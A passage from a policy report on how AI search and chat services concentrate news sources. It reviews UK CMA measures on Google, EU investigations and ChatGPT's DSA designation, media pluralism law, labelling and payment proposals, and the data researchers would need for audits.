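| Separate crawlers for ordinary search and AI | Better controls would be as effective and more proportionate |

The CMA had a reasonable case on the first point, since it saw no evidence that Google was less factual than comparable services. But it could have dealt with the disadvantage only by regulating the others too, and its powers under this decision cover only Google. Google must still explain how it ensures and measures factual accuracy, but outsiders can't tell whether its methods work without seeing the figures.

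Publishers who find a mistake can use Google's existing thumbs-down button or withdraw the affected pages. Withdrawing a page protects the newspaper's name, but it doesn't alert people who already saw the mistake.

The CMA was also investigating Meta's terms for publishers, Stanciuc (2026) reported on 1 November in *CMA opens Meta investigation over use of publishers' content for AI*. It has proposed that people choose a search service from a screen with 12 places, some of which could go to AI assistants. Under the proposal, Chrome users on desktop computers and Apple's mobile devices couldn't skip the screen, Rijo (2026) reports in *Google faces 12-slot UK search choice screen open to AI assistants*. The CMA was still analysing responses in late October, according to its page *Google's general search services* (2026). If people used a wider range of assistants, their news could come from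 more outlets, though the effect would be smaller if the assistants shared an index.

### What the EU is doing

In December 2025 the European Commission opened a competition investigation into Google's use of online content for AI. The Commission is examining whether Google imposes unfair terms on publishers and gives itself privileged access to their work, according to SCL's *European Commission investigates Google for using online content for AI purposes* (2025).

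Google announced its opt-out in June 2026, on the day of the CMA's order, and offered it worldwide. In July, the Commission asked publishers in a questionnaire whether they would use it. Stanciuc points out that publishers may lose visits to the summaries if they stay in, or lose their place in the part of the page people see first if they opt out.

French publishers say they still have no effective control. On 29 October five of their organisations announced a complaint to the Commission about AI Overviews and AI Mode, which Google had launched in France in July. Their public statement contains no traffic figures (Rijo 2026, *Google faces EU complaint from five French publisher groups over AI Overviews*). The Commission's investigation could end in binding changes or a fine of up to 10% of Google's global annual revenue.

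The EU's Digital Services Act may be more useful for tracking sources. On 31 August 2026 the Commission designated ChatGPT a very large online search engine. OpenAI reported 159.1 million users of its search function in the EU. Vermeulen and Lemoine (2026) explain in *What ChatGPT's DSA Designation Means for OpenAI and the EU* that the designation requires risk assessments, independent audits and access to data for that function. The risk assessments must cover threats to media freedom and pluralism. Designated services normally have four months to comply, so the duties should begin around the end of December.

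Stan (2026) writes in *Why the EU called ChatGPT a search engine, not a platform* that the designation covers "the part of ChatGPT that retrieves, not the part that talks". That could leave a gap, because a chatbot can also answer a news question from memory. Regulators may have to decide whether a faulty summary of a fetched page counts as retrieval.

### Rules written for owners

Traditional laws on media pluralism limit how many newspapers or channels one company can own, or let regulators block mergers. Carragher and Carley argue that these rules now fail to address the bigger source of variation. An AI system can change which outlets people see in dozens of countries without its developer buying any of those outlets, and no media regulator holds it to account. They want competition law to cover AI systems as well.

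They also suggest that a reader's choice of assistant may affect concentration more than the country they live in, but their published figures don't clearly support this. Gemini's median ratio of citation concentration to traffic concentration is about 1.7 times Grok's, while ownership concentration varies more than threefold between countries, from fewer than three effective owners to more than ten. The case for extending the rules doesn't depend on that comparison, because a merger regulator has no deal to review when a company changes its ranking software.

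The EU may be able to use existing law. The Commission has been examining whether AI Overviews comply with the media diversity rules in the European Media Freedom Act, according to heise online's *Fewer clicks on the web?*. But the act's test for media concentration applies to mergers, so it has the limitation Carragher and Carley describe.

### Labels and payment

IPPR's *ChatGPT draws more on GB News, Al Jazeera, and Marie Claire* (2026) recommends standard "nutrition labels" in the UK to show where AI news answers come from and how they are shaped. It also recommends fair payment through collective licences that include a wide range of publishers, and public money for an AI news service led by the BBC.

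A nutrition label would be most useful if it listed origins as well as outlets.

Collective licences would give newspapers more bargaining power. If one newspaper withdraws, an AI system can use other outlets' versions of its stories, but that is harder if most newspapers withdraw together. The CMA has left payment for later, though it says it could propose further measures to ensure "a fair exchange of value". In France, a press association asked the national competition authority in August to make Google pay for AI Overviews (Stanciuc, 2026, *French media ask the competition watchdog to make Google pay*).

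Laws that make platforms pay for news can backfire. When Canada passed its Online News Act in 2023, Meta blocked news on Facebook and Instagram there rather than pay. Google agreed to pay C$100 million a year, which publishers share largely according to how many journalists they employ. This formula entrenches large publishers less than payment by citation would, because a small paper gets money for its reporter even if no chatbot cites it. But publishers get as much for a journalist who rewrites dispatches as for one who investigates.

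### Objections to intervening

Opt-outs can make digests less reliable. If a system picks five pages at random from 20, of which ten are reliable, it will include 2.5 reliable pages on average. If the publishers of six reliable pages opt out, the average falls to 1.4. The BBC's absence from ChatGPT in IPPR's test shows that a digest can lose even a country's most popular news source. Publishers still have good reason to opt out, since a publisher that can't refuse to let its work be used has little chance of being paid for it.

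Governments could also abuse rules about which sources a digest must use. A ministry that can require an AI system to include certain outlets may also be able to push critical ones out. In Carragher and Carley's data from 122 countries, press freedom tends to be lower where state-controlled outlets have more of the news traffic and higher where independent public broadcasters do. Both correlations are modest and don't establish causation, but they suggest that a BBC-led service would need strong protection from ministers. Requiring companies only to reveal their sources carries less risk than telling them which sources to use.

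### What outside researchers would need

Researchers can't tell whether digests are narrowing the news from a single audit, because companies replace their models every few months. They would have to ask the same kinds of questions repeatedly, in several languages and through the products people actually use. For each answer, they would need to know:

- when the system wrote it and which version of the model it used
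- which queries it sent and which pages it fetched, including those it didn't cite
- which extracts the model received and which copies the software had grouped together
- whether a licence or a publisher's opt-out had affected the choice

They would also need samples of real scheduled digests from people who agreed to share them, with private details removed. And they would need permission to run automated tests, which a product's terms of use may forbid.

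The samples must be large enough to detect gradual change. If half of the claims in digests had a single origin, researchers would need to trace about 385 claims in each round to have an 80% chance of detecting a ten-point change. For a five-point change they would need about 1,560.

Under the Digital Services Act, approved researchers can ask a national regulator to request some of this data from a designated service. In Britain, Google must report to the CMA every six months for the first year, and then annually if the CMA is satisfied. The CMA expects to require a public version of these reports. It may use the number of links in AI answers to judge whether attribution is working, but that number would also rise if Google linked to more copies of the same article.
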